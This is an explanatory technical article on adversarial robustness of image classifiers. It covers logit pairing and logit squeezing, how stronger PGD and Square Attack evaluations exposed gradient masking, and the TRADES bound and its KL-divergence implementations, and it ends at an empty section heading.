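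Clean logit pairing splits a batch of clean images into random pairs and penalises the squared distance between the logits in each pair. The two images usually belong to different classes and should have different logits, but shrinking all the logits reduces the penalty without changing the predictions. For example, if a cat image has logits (3, 0, 0) and a truck image has logits (0, 3, 0), the squared distance is 18. Halving all the logits reduces it to 4.5 and leaves both predictions correct. Cross-entropy keeps the classes apart while the penalty pulls the logits closer together, so the trained network has smaller gaps between its logits and makes less confident predictions.

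Logit squeezing drops the pairs and penalises ‖z(x)‖², the squared length of each image's logit vector. The expected value of this penalty is the variance of the logits across the dataset plus the squared length of their mean. In clean logit pairing, the expected squared distance between the logits of two images drawn independently at random is twice that variance. If the mean is zero, the expected penalties therefore differ only by a factor of two.

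Kannan and colleagues compared their approach with label smoothing, an older technique that gives the correct class a target probability slightly below 1 and divides the remainder among the other classes. Logit squeezing also makes the probabilities smoother, by keeping the logits small. But it severely penalises logits of (1003, 1001, 1000), while label smoothing treats them the same as (3, 1, 0) because they give the same probabilities.

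"Adversarial Logit Pairing" added Gaussian noise to the training images before applying its two low-compute methods, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. On MNIST, the noise alone raised accuracy under PGD attack from nearly zero to about 25%, and adding logit squeezing raised it to 86.4%.

### Setting the pairing weight

Kannan and colleagues varied the weight of clean logit pairing and logit squeezing on MNIST to see whether they could use it to control robustness. Squeezing scored slightly higher than clean pairing. The suitable weight can vary between datasets. When Mosbach and colleagues retrained these methods, they used a squeezing weight of 0.5 on MNIST, 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For ALP they used 1.0 on MNIST and 0.5 on the other two.

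Published values of λ are hard to compare because the pairing term depends on the scale of the logits and the number of classes. Averaging the squared logit differences instead of summing them makes the same λ ten times weaker on CIFAR-10 and a thousand times weaker on ImageNet.

### The reported results

Kannan and colleagues compared ALP with mixed-minibatch adversarial training on three datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers. The last three columns give accuracy under a white-box PGD attack.

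| Dataset | ε | Attack steps | Adversarial training | ALP | Without attacks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (on a 0–1 scale) | 40 | 93.2% | 96.4% | 86.4% (logit squeezing) |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 10 | 44.4% | 46.9% | 39.1% (clean logit pairing) |
| ImageNet | 16/255 | At most 10 | 3.9% | 27.9% | – |

The gains on the two smaller datasets are modest. On MNIST, ALP raised accuracy under attack by 3.2 percentage points. Using more attack steps and restarts had lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by 3.9 points, so a difference of this size could depend on the attack.

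The proposal attracted attention because of its ImageNet results. The paper's headline comparison uses the 1.5% achieved by the best earlier defence. Compared with the paper's own adversarially trained baseline, ALP raised accuracy on adversarial images from 3.9% to 27.9%, a factor of seven. These figures are for InceptionV3, a standard image network. A different architecture, ResNet-101, reached 30.2% with ALP, compared with 1.6% with label smoothing and 0.1% with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Accuracy on clean images fell to 72%.

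The ImageNet attacks were targeted, and accuracy here means the share of attacked images that the network still classified correctly. An untargeted attacker has an easier task, so even if the 27.9% figure had been correct, it would not have been robust accuracy in the usual sense.

Kannan and colleagues also ran black-box tests, in which the attacker builds adversarial inputs on one network and tries them on another. Such inputs often work on other networks, a property that Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, list as transferability. ALP raised black-box accuracy on ImageNet from 36.5% to about 47%. The leading black-box defence at the time was ensemble adversarial training, which trains on adversarial inputs built on other networks. All ten of the top defence teams in a 2017 competition had used it. The accuracy of ensemble adversarial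 training had been 66.6%, but adversarial inputs built on an ALP network reduced it to 47.1%, which left ALP tied for the best black-box result.

Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing, which need little compute, did well in black-box tests. Logit squeezing scored 96.8% on MNIST, compared with 96.0% for adversarial training, and clean logit pairing scored 55.8% on SVHN, compared with 55.4%. Kannan and colleagues called both methods competitive with adversarial training and hoped they would lead to other defences that need almost no extra compute. Mosbach and colleagues later used a stronger white-box attack to reduce the accuracy of both methods on MNIST to 5% or less.

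All these numbers are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not certified their models' robustness. Certification methods at the time either could not handle networks as large as theirs or gave tight bounds only for networks trained to be easy to certify. They warned that someone might develop attacks against ALP, and that the method was not yet enough to secure a real system. When Engstrom and colleagues told them of the 0.6% result, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged it but said that the ImageNet figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models.

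## What stronger attacks showed about logit pairing

The robustness reported for logit pairing depended heavily on the attack's settings. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) measured 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against PGD with at most ten steps. They released code and some trained models in July 2018, and two groups of researchers re-tested the method within months. The same kind of attack, run with more steps, larger steps and more starting points, brought most of the models close to zero accuracy, although ALP kept a small advantage on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

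### The released ImageNet model

Engstrom and colleagues started with the released evaluation code, which runs 20 PGD steps by default. Raising the number to 100 significantly lowered accuracy. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged, keeping the original perturbation limit of ε = 16/255. According to their code page, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the network classified ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

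Their targeted attack, which aimed at a random wrong class for each image, produced that class 98.6% of the time. The network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and put the remaining 0.8% in some other wrong class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An undefended network also scored roughly 0% at this limit, so ALP's only benefit there was that PGD generally needed more steps to succeed.

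To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues changed individual test images in two directions and plotted the loss as the height of a surface. One direction followed the sign of the gradient, as PGD's first step does, and the other raised or lowered each pixel value at random. Around some images, the ALP network's surface was bumpier than the ordinary network's and lower close to the original image.

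They objected to ALP's use of targeted attacks in training. They also objected to its loss on clean images, which the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues leaves out. The released model applied its classification loss only to clean images.

Both points are correct, but neither alone can explain the collapse. TRADES also applies its classification loss only to clean images, and its CIFAR-10 network was still 56.43% accurate against 1,000 steps of PGD. Training against targeted attacks can also work on ImageNet. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie et al., 2018) did this without pairing, and one of its networks kept 39.2% accuracy under a 2,000-step targeted attack.

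Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other models. Engstrom and colleagues noted in July 2018 that the ALP team was investigating those models. In December, Xie and colleagues still described ALP's robustness as "subject to controversy", and no result of the investigation seems to have appeared since. Nobody outside the team could attack the models behind the 27.9% figure, so it was never directly refuted or confirmed.

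### How gradient masking stalls an attack

An attack can fail because the network is robust, with its decision boundary far from the image, or because the attack cannot find a boundary that is close. The example below shows the second case, using two networks, two classes and an attacker who may move an image up to six levels in one direction. A margin of zero counts as an error.

| Levels moved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
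|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, smooth network | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cross-entropy, smooth network | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| Margin, bumpy network | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cross-entropy, bumpy network | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.31 |

Both networks misclassify the image once it has moved four levels, so they are equally robust. PGD with a step of one level gets very different results on them:

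1. On the smooth network, the loss rises at every step. PGD moves from 0 to 1 to 2 and onwards, and crosses the boundary at 4.
2. On the bumpy network, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.20 over the first level, so PGD moves to 1.
3. Beyond that point the loss falls to 0.08. The gradient now points backwards, and PGD stays near the small peak at 1 however many steps it takes.
4. The prediction there is still correct, so the attacker records the image as robust.

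A step of four levels would jump over the dip and land on the boundary. A second run that happened to start at 3 would also succeed, because the loss rises from there all the way to the boundary. A real image has thousands of pixel values to change, so there is often a path around a dip, and a longer run may find it. This is probably why extra steps worked on the ImageNet model.

A very flat loss surface can stall PGD too. If the loss barely changes around the image, small irregularities determine the sign of each gradient, and successive steps may cancel out instead of adding up.

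*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) lists three common ways to mask gradients: adding layers with no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression; making the gradient vanish numerically; and reshaping the loss around each data point. Large logits can make the gradient vanish numerically, but logit pairing and squeezing make logits smaller, so the shape of the loss better explains their masking. The paper also says that a little random noise at the start of an attack can escape this kind of masking, but one random start was often not enough against logit pairing.

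The value of restarts depends on how rare good starting points are. If a single random start succeeds with probability q, then at least one of r starts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r. For an image with q = 0.001, the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time with one start, 9.5% with 100 starts, and 99.995% with 10,000.

### Larger steps and 10,000 restarts

Mosbach and colleagues tested all three of the 2018 methods in October of that year. The ALP team had not released models trained with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, adding Gaussian noise as in the original training method. They also trained several versions of ALP and evaluated each network on 1,000 test images.

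For each model, they first searched over PGD's step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starts. The usual settings worked poorly on MNIST, where ε is 76.5 on the 0–255 scale, so a pixel value can vary across a range of 153 levels. The standard 40 steps of 2.55 levels move a pixel at most 102 levels, so a pixel that starts at one end of its range cannot reach the other. The strongest attack used 200 steps of 50 levels, from 10,000 starts.

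On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, ε was 16. The standard attack took ten steps of two levels each, and the strongest took 400 steps of four levels each from 100 starts. The table gives accuracy under the standard attack, then under the strongest. On Tiny ImageNet, both training and testing used targeted attacks.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.4% |
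| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| ALP, cross-entropy on clean images only | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial training, half the images perturbed | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
| The same, with ALP | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
| Adversarial training, all images perturbed | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
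| The same, with ALP | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

#### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

The two methods that need less computation fail on all three datasets. On MNIST, better step settings caused about half of the drop in accuracy under attack, reducing logit squeezing from 70.6% to 39.0% with a single start, and the restarts caused the rest. For some images, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss that each of the 10,000 runs reached. They marked a loss of −ln(0.1), or 2.30, because any higher loss guarantees an error with ten classes. Above that mark, the true class has a probability below 0.1, so the other nine share more than 0.9 and at least one must have a higher probability than the true class. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 runs passed the mark.

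An attack of this size takes up to two million gradient calculations per image. On their code page, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, Mosbach and colleagues therefore invited others to find attacks that could break the same models with less computation. Two of the group later found one, described in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). It uses random search, changing the pixels in a randomly placed square and keeping the change if it helps the attack. A single run of at most 20,000 queries, with no gradients, reduced accuracy on MNIST to 6.1% for clean logit pairing and 2.6% for logit squeezing.

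By the standard of Carlini and colleagues, this is strong evidence of masking, since one standard run of PGD had left the squeezed network at 70.6% accuracy. Some attacks that avoid exact gradients still fail to reveal the problem. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates gradients from the outputs at nearby points, and one start left the squeezed network at 54.1%. SPSA climbs the same bumpy loss surface as PGD, so it can get stuck in the same places.

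#### Adversarial logit pairing

ALP did much better than the methods that take less computation. On MNIST it kept 88.9% accuracy under attack, about the same as adversarial training, even when the classification loss applied only to clean images. The pairing term still used adversarial copies in that training. Adding ALP to adversarial training raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when half the images were perturbed and lowered it by 2.3 points when all of them were.

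With 1,000 test images, each MNIST figure near 88% has a standard error of about one point, so these differences are hard to distinguish from chance. ALP's clearest gains were 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points on Tiny ImageNet, both with half the images perturbed. With all images perturbed, ALP made almost no difference on either dataset, and it reduced clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 41.2% to 37.0%.

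A possible reason is that pairing and full adversarial training have partly the same effect. The pairing term gives perturbed examples more weight in training when half the batch is clean, but the classification loss already does this when the whole batch is perturbed.

Mosbach and colleagues were not sure that even the gains reflected real robustness, since a distorted loss surface could also produce them. Their plots of the loss surface do not settle the question. The MNIST network trained with ALP and a clean classification loss has a local maximum of the loss at the input, which might suggest masking, but it withstood all 10,000 restarts. The corresponding CIFAR-10 network has a smoother surface, and 100 restarts lowered its accuracy only from 11.7% to 10.7%. Each plot also shows only two directions out of thousands, so the plots are more useful for choosing which attack to try than for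 judging whether a network is robust.

### Why the two tests reached different verdicts on ALP

Engstrom and colleagues concluded that ALP was not robust, while Mosbach and colleagues found that it might help a little, but they tested different networks. Engstrom and colleagues attacked one ImageNet model whose classification loss covered only clean images. Mosbach and colleagues trained both that version and the mixed version that Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended, which also applies cross-entropy to perturbed images.

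On Tiny ImageNet, the version with a clean classification loss ended at 0.8% accuracy, close to the 0.6% that Engstrom and colleagues measured on ImageNet after similar training. Mosbach and colleagues also attacked a released model that the ALP team had trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. It was 72.0% accurate on clean images and 31.8% accurate under the standard attack. Longer runs with larger steps cut its accuracy under attack to 10.0%, and restarts cut it to 3.6%.

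Applying cross-entropy to the perturbed images raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 0.8% to 13.5% on Tiny ImageNet, but made almost no difference on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The squared distance between logits could therefore provide the defence without this term on the two easier datasets, but not on Tiny ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues do not explain why. A possible reason is that with 200 classes instead of ten, a small distance leaves more ways for the prediction to change, and a weak attack during training is more likely to miss the important ones.

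The experiments in their appendix support the objection to targeted training. When they switched the training attack from targeted to untargeted, accuracy without ALP rose from 9.4% to 17.9%, a larger gain than ALP had given. Adding ALP raised it further, to 20.1%, but cut clean accuracy from 54.7% to 37.4%. Untargeted training scored lower only when the network trained on perturbed images alone (12.5% against 16.3%). The untargeted network in that comparison was only 19.6% accurate on clean images, so its training had largely failed.

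### Attempts to rescue logit squeezing

Some researchers continued to work on small logits after these results, partly because the methods are so cheap. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, argued in 2019 that squeezing could replace adversarial training if it was strong enough and came with Gaussian noise. They began with an estimate of how far an attacker must move each pixel to change the prediction:

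ε_L = (true class's logit − other class's logit) / ‖difference between the two logits' gradients‖₁

The numerator is the gap the attacker must close, and the denominator is how much the gap shrinks when every pixel moves one level in the worst direction. If the gap is 2 and shrinks by 0.4 per level, the attacker needs five levels. Halving all the logits halves both numbers, so the attacker still needs five levels. Squeezing can therefore help only if it reduces the network's gradients by a larger factor than its gaps.

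The noise appears to be essential. On MNIST, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on cross-entropy was 0% with label smoothing alone, at most 14% with noise alone, and up to 84% with both. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that a penalty on clean images shapes the network only at those images, and that noise extends the effect to the area around them.

On CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, a heavily squeezed network was 52.3% accurate against 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. It was also more accurate on clean images. Shafahi and colleagues knew of the masking problem and ran several checks:

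- Nine random starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 49.9%.
- With an attack loss based on the logits, accuracy fell from 49.7% at 20 steps to 42.4% at 100 and 40.9% at 1,000.
- With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy fell to zero.
- The loss surface looked smooth around the eight images they plotted.

They concluded that the network was not masking its gradients, but the second check suggests that it was. Nearly nine points of the apparent robustness came from stopping the attack early, and they acknowledge that at 1,000 steps the squeezed network was less robust than the adversarially trained one. The unlimited attack is a weak test because an attacker who can change each pixel by half its range can turn every image into the same grey square, and a classifier's answer for that square can be right for at most one class. They also did not report an attack that combined many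 steps with many restarts, which had broken the squeezed networks of Mosbach and colleagues.

The estimate ε_L has the same weakness as PGD because it relies on the gradient at the clean image. It is accurate only if the logits change at a steady rate out to the boundary. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) makes this condition a training goal by rewarding a loss that is nearly linear around each image. The gradient then stays informative further from the image, so PGD needs fewer steps to find strong perturbations during training. This made training five times faster than ordinary adversarial training.

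#### Bounding the logits

Keeping logits small was not enough to make networks robust. In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) limited the logits with tanh, an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1, but the networks were still vulnerable.

Their explanation starts from cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the true class's logit rises, so the ideal logits are infinite. A squeezing penalty of (λ/2)‖z‖² makes them finite. At the optimum, the true class has a logit of (1 − p)/λ, where p is its probability, and each other class k has a logit of −p_k/λ, where p_k is that class's probability. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the true class gets a logit of 1.34 and the others get −0.15, so the true class's probability is only 33% but still the highest. Tanh limits the final logits but not its inputs. Training keeps increasing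 those inputs, and they can change sharply when the image changes slightly.

Kanai and colleagues replaced tanh with a similar function that peaks at a finite input and then declines slightly. Because the decline could mislead gradient attacks, they built attacks on a copy of each network that used tanh instead, then tried them on the original. For networks without adversarial training, these attacks worked better than direct ones when ε exceeded 10/255, so part of the apparent robustness at large perturbations came from misleading gradients. At smaller perturbations, using the tanh copy did not help the attacker.

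They also ran Square Attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with two sizes of network:

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, adversarially trained | WideResNet | WideResNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logit penalty | 0.3% | 54.5% | 0.2% | 59.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 20.1% | 55.4% | 30.2% | 59.7% |
| Label smoothing | 27.6% | 55.6% | 38.4% | 60.0% |
| Bounded function | 31.7% | 53.8% | 30.8% | 60.9% |

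Kanai and colleagues infer that small logits do more than hide gradients, since this attack uses none. That is a fair reading of the first and third columns, with some reservations. They allowed 5,000 queries, a quarter of what Andriushchenko and colleagues had used, and chose the strength of each penalty separately for each attack, which favours the defence. They also halved the perturbation from ε = 16/255, at which Square Attack had left a squeezed CIFAR-10 network at 7.2% and PGD with restarts had left it at 1.7%. Squeezing may therefore move the decision boundary a little, but much less than adversarial training does. None of the three methods added more than 1.2 points when combined with adversarial training, and each figure comes from a single trained network.

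### What remains of the 2018 claims

The best evidence that ALP improves on adversarial training comes from Summers and Dinneen's *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019). They trained CIFAR-10 networks entirely on perturbed images and attacked them with 1,000 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 48.3% with ALP and 45.2% without it, and both figures were almost the same as after 20 steps. With label smoothing alone, accuracy fell from 34.4% after 20 steps to 7.2% after 1,000.

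Under SPSA, however, ALP's lead shrank from 3.1 points to 0.7, with 46.1% for ALP and 45.4% for adversarial training. Summers and Dinneen think ALP probably masks gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD cannot detect, but they also see a real gain in robustness. The gain is too small to be sure of, because they ran SPSA on 1,000 images, which gives each figure a standard error of about 1.6 points.

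Much of whatever ALP gains may not come from comparing the two images. The squared distance expands to

‖z − z′‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z·z′ + ‖z′‖²

and only the middle term links the clean logits to the adversarial ones. The other two are squeezing penalties. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, ALP cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding plain squeezing to adversarial training recovered slightly more than half of ALP's improvement, while adding it to ALP made the network less robust. Squeezing fails as a replacement for adversarial training, then, but it may account for about half of what ALP adds to it.

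The ImageNet claim has held up worst, and not only because of the attacks. Kannan and colleagues presented ALP as the way to make adversarial training work at that scale, where their own adversarially trained baseline reached 3.9% accuracy. Xie and colleagues showed that the baseline was the problem. They trained only on perturbed images, with 30 attack steps per image, on 128 GPUs for about 38 hours. Their ResNet-101 was 49.7% accurate against ten steps of PGD at the same ε, with no pairing term. They caution that the networks and implementations differ, so the comparison with ALP's 27.9% is between whole systems. A larger network, ResNet-152, was 52.5% accurate against ten steps and 39.2% against 2,000, by which point its accuracy had almost stopped falling.

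## TRADES: a matching loss derived from an error bound

Kannan and colleagues chose ALP's squared distance because it did best in their experiments. Zhang and colleagues instead derived the matching term in their method, TRADES, from an upper bound on robust error. TRADES kept most of its reported robustness when other researchers attacked it, and the top-ranked CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench uses its loss. But the proof covers only a two-class loss, and most code replaces that loss with a KL divergence that the proof does not cover.

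### The upper bound

The theorem concerns two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier computes a single score f(x), and the score's sign is its prediction. The product f(x)·y is therefore positive when the prediction is right, and f(x)·f(x′) is positive when the predictions on x and x′ agree. For every λ > 0,

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + average of [ max over allowed x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

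- R_rob(f) is the robust error, and R*_nat is the lowest natural error that any classifier could reach on the data. It is above zero if some inputs are ambiguous.
- φ is a calibrated surrogate loss that is never negative and is at least 1 when its argument is zero or less. The hinge loss and the base-2 logistic loss both qualify.
- R_φ(f) is the average of φ(f(x)·y) on clean inputs, and R*_φ is its lowest possible value.
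- ψ converts extra errors into extra surrogate loss, so its inverse ψ⁻¹ converts extra loss into the largest number of extra errors it allows.

For example, if the inputs in a group belong to the positive class 70% of the time, predicting "negative" for them raises the error rate from 0.3 to 0.7, an excess of 0.4. The lowest possible hinge loss on the group is 0.6, or 1 if the prediction has the wrong sign, and ψ(0.4) is the difference, 0.4. For the logistic loss, the two values are 0.88 and 1, so ψ(0.4) is only 0.12. The logistic loss therefore gives a weaker guarantee. An excess loss of 0.1 allows up to 36.8 percentage points of extra error with the logistic loss, compared with 10 with the hinge loss.

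The proof has four steps:

1. Robust error is natural error plus boundary error. The left-hand side is therefore the excess natural error plus the boundary error.
2. The excess natural error is at most ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ). Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved this in 2006 for every calibrated loss. (Jordan is also an author of the TRADES paper.)
3. The boundary error is at most the share of inputs for which some allowed x′ changes the prediction.
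4. If the prediction changes, f(x)·f(x′) is zero or negative, and dividing by λ leaves it so. φ is then at least 1. If the prediction stays the same, φ is at least 0. Either way φ is no smaller than the disagreement indicator, and averaging gives the last term of the bound.

Suppose the clean score is 2 and λ is 1. An attack that takes the score to −0.5 gives a product of −1 and a hinge loss of 2. An attack that takes it only to 0.1 does not change the prediction, but the hinge loss is still 0.8 because the score is close to zero. Dividing both scores by ten raises that loss to 0.998. A network therefore can't reduce this matching term by shrinking its outputs, as it can with ALP's squared distance.

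### What the lower bound shows

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight in the worst case. For any excess robust error between 0 and 1, they construct a data distribution, a classifier and a value of λ that bring the two sides of the inequality arbitrarily close. Therefore, no smaller bound of this form can hold for every distribution and classifier.

The construction for the lower bound uses two input points and a classifier that predicts "negative" everywhere. No perturbation can change its prediction, so its boundary error is zero, and a very small λ makes the matching term almost zero too. All the excess error is natural error. The tightness therefore comes from the 2006 result on ordinary classification, and the lower bound does not show that the matching term closely estimates boundary error.

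Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly on real images. They trained networks with the hinge loss to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, at four values of λ, and estimated both sides of the inequality. The sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they describe as very small, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error. Almost all of the bound came from the matching term, which was about 0.012, while the clean loss was below 0.001.

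### How λ changes the preferred classifier

The theorem holds for every positive λ, so it is no help in choosing one. But the choice can determine which classifier training favours. In the earlier example, inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the correct class alternates every ε. The table compares the hinge losses of a classifier that follows the alternation, with scores of +1 and −1, and one whose score is always +1.

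| | Follows the alternation | Always +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0% | 50% |
| Robust error | 100% | 50% |
| Clean loss | 0 | 1 |
| Matching term, λ = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total, λ = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Matching term, λ = 4 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Total, λ = 4 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

With the hinge loss, each total is also the theorem's upper bound on robust error. All four bounds are valid, since none is below the true robust error. But at λ = 4, the classifier with the lower bound has twice the robust error of the other. According to Zhang and colleagues, training tends towards the classifier with no natural error as λ grows, and towards the constant classifier as λ shrinks.

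### One training step

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a loss L that compares two sets of class probabilities, and they move λ outside it:

minimise over θ the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over allowed x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The pairing weight is therefore 1/λ, which later work usually writes as β. One step of training runs as follows:

1. Copy each clean image in the batch and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one colour level.
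2. Run PGD on the copy to raise L(f(x), f(x′)). For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues take ten steps of 0.007, with ε = 0.031 on a 0–1 scale.
3. Add the clean cross-entropy to the matching term, weighted by 1/λ, and update the weights to lower the total.

The noise serves the same purpose as in virtual adversarial training. The distance has zero gradient at the clean image, so without the noise the attack would never leave it. ALP's attack doesn't have this problem because it uses the cross-entropy for a particular class, which usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

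| | ALP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the attack | A wrong class | A prediction unlike the clean one |
| Classification loss | Clean and adversarial images, in the main version | Clean images only |
| Matching term | Squared distance between logits | Cross-entropy or KL divergence between probabilities |
| Pairing weight | λ | 1/λ |

On an image that the network classifies correctly, an untargeted ALP attack and a TRADES attack have much the same aim. But on an image that the network misclassifies, the ALP attack lowers the true class's probability further, while the TRADES attack moves the prediction away from the current wrong answer, possibly towards the right one.

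### From the theorem to the code

The algorithm differs from the theorem in several ways. Zhang and colleagues leave out ψ⁻¹ to keep the implementation simple, and rely on λ to compensate. The algorithm also uses ten attack steps instead of finding the exact maximum, so it can underestimate the matching term. Most importantly, the paper specifies cross-entropy for L, but researchers generally use KL divergence. Torchattacks, a library of attacks, uses KL divergence in its version of the TRADES attack, and *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the method that way.

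Zhang, Yu and colleagues stress on their code page that the matching loss should be calibrated, unlike ALP's squared distance, but step 4 of the proof needs a loss that is at least 1 whenever the prediction changes. Cross-entropy between two predictions has this property if it is measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms. With two classes, the smallest change that counts as changing the prediction moves it to an exact tie, (0.5, 0.5). The cross-entropy there is 1 bit whatever the clean prediction was, and it only rises as the adversarial prediction moves further toward the other class.

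KL divergence is this cross-entropy minus the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how unsure that prediction is. Subtracting it removes the guarantee:

| Clean prediction | Adversarial prediction | Class changes? | Cross-entropy | Clean entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | Yes | 1.0009 bits | 0.9997 bits | 0.0012 bits |
| (0.90, 0.10) | (0.49, 0.51) | Yes | 1.023 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.554 bits |
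| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.51, 0.49) | No | 0.9997 bits | 0.9997 bits | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | No | 0.081 bits | 0.081 bits | 0 |

In the top row the attack succeeds, but the KL divergence is almost zero (0.0008 using natural logarithms, as most code does). Even with a pairing weight of 6, it would add less than 0.005 to the loss. The average KL divergence can therefore be close to zero while the boundary error is 100%, if every clean prediction is nearly a tie.

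*Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) explains the small value by drawing the two-class KL divergence as the gap between the negative entropy curve and its tangent line at the adversarial prediction. The curve is smooth at (0.5, 0.5), so the gap does not change abruptly at the decision boundary. For nearby predictions, the gap grows with the square of the difference between them, so a difference of 0.02 gives a tiny value whether or not the predictions are on opposite sides of the boundary.

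Dropping the entropy changes the weight update but not the attack. The clean prediction stays fixed while the attack runs, so its entropy is constant and both losses have the same gradient with respect to the pixels. Under cross-entropy, two identical predictions of (0.51, 0.49) still have a loss of almost one bit, so training pushes the network to be confident as well as consistent. Under KL divergence their loss is zero, which is an advantage on ambiguous images because the network can remain uncertain about them. But KL divergence also brings back the weakness of ALP's distance, because shrinking all the logits moves every prediction towards a tie and lowers the matching term.

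Having many classes may also make TRADES unstable. Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, report that TRADES was unstable and failed to converge when they trained it on ImageNet. They note that a typical prediction there has a few large probabilities and nearly a thousand small ones, and that the KL divergence adds up the differences in all of them. They argue that the unlikely classes dominate the total, although they don't affect which class is predicted. KL divergence weights each class by its clean probability, so this can happen only if the unlikely classes together hold a fair amount of probability. If they share 0.2 and the attack divides each of their probabilities by ten, they add 0.46 to the divergence in natural logarithms. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

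### The 2019 results

TRADES worked well in practice despite the proof's limits. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used the same wide network as Mądry and colleagues and attacked both versions with 20 steps of PGD. With 1/λ = 6, TRADES had 56.61% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.04% for adversarial training, but its accuracy on clean images was slightly lower, at 84.92% against 87.30%. With 1/λ = 1, TRADES was more accurate than adversarial training on both measures, at 88.64% on clean images and 49.14% under attack.

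TRADES also won the defence track of a 2018 competition on Tiny ImageNet, ahead of almost 2,000 other submissions. Models were scored by the average size of the smallest perturbation that fooled them, and TRADES beat the runner-up by 11.41%. The attackers saw only the predicted labels and had no gradients, so gradient masking alone is unlikely to explain the win.

To show the effect of the pairing weight, Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, at ten values of 1/λ. These are five of them, with accuracy under 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 and 40 steps on MNIST:

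| 1/λ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 99.16% | 95.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

(The MNIST column comes from a small convolutional network at ε = 0.1, an easier setting than the usual 0.3.)

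On CIFAR-10, as 1/λ increases, TRADES gains steadily less accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy it loses. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack by 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5. The last step of that range, from 4 to 5, accounted for only 0.4 points of the gain but 1.2 points of the loss.

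### Results under AutoAttack

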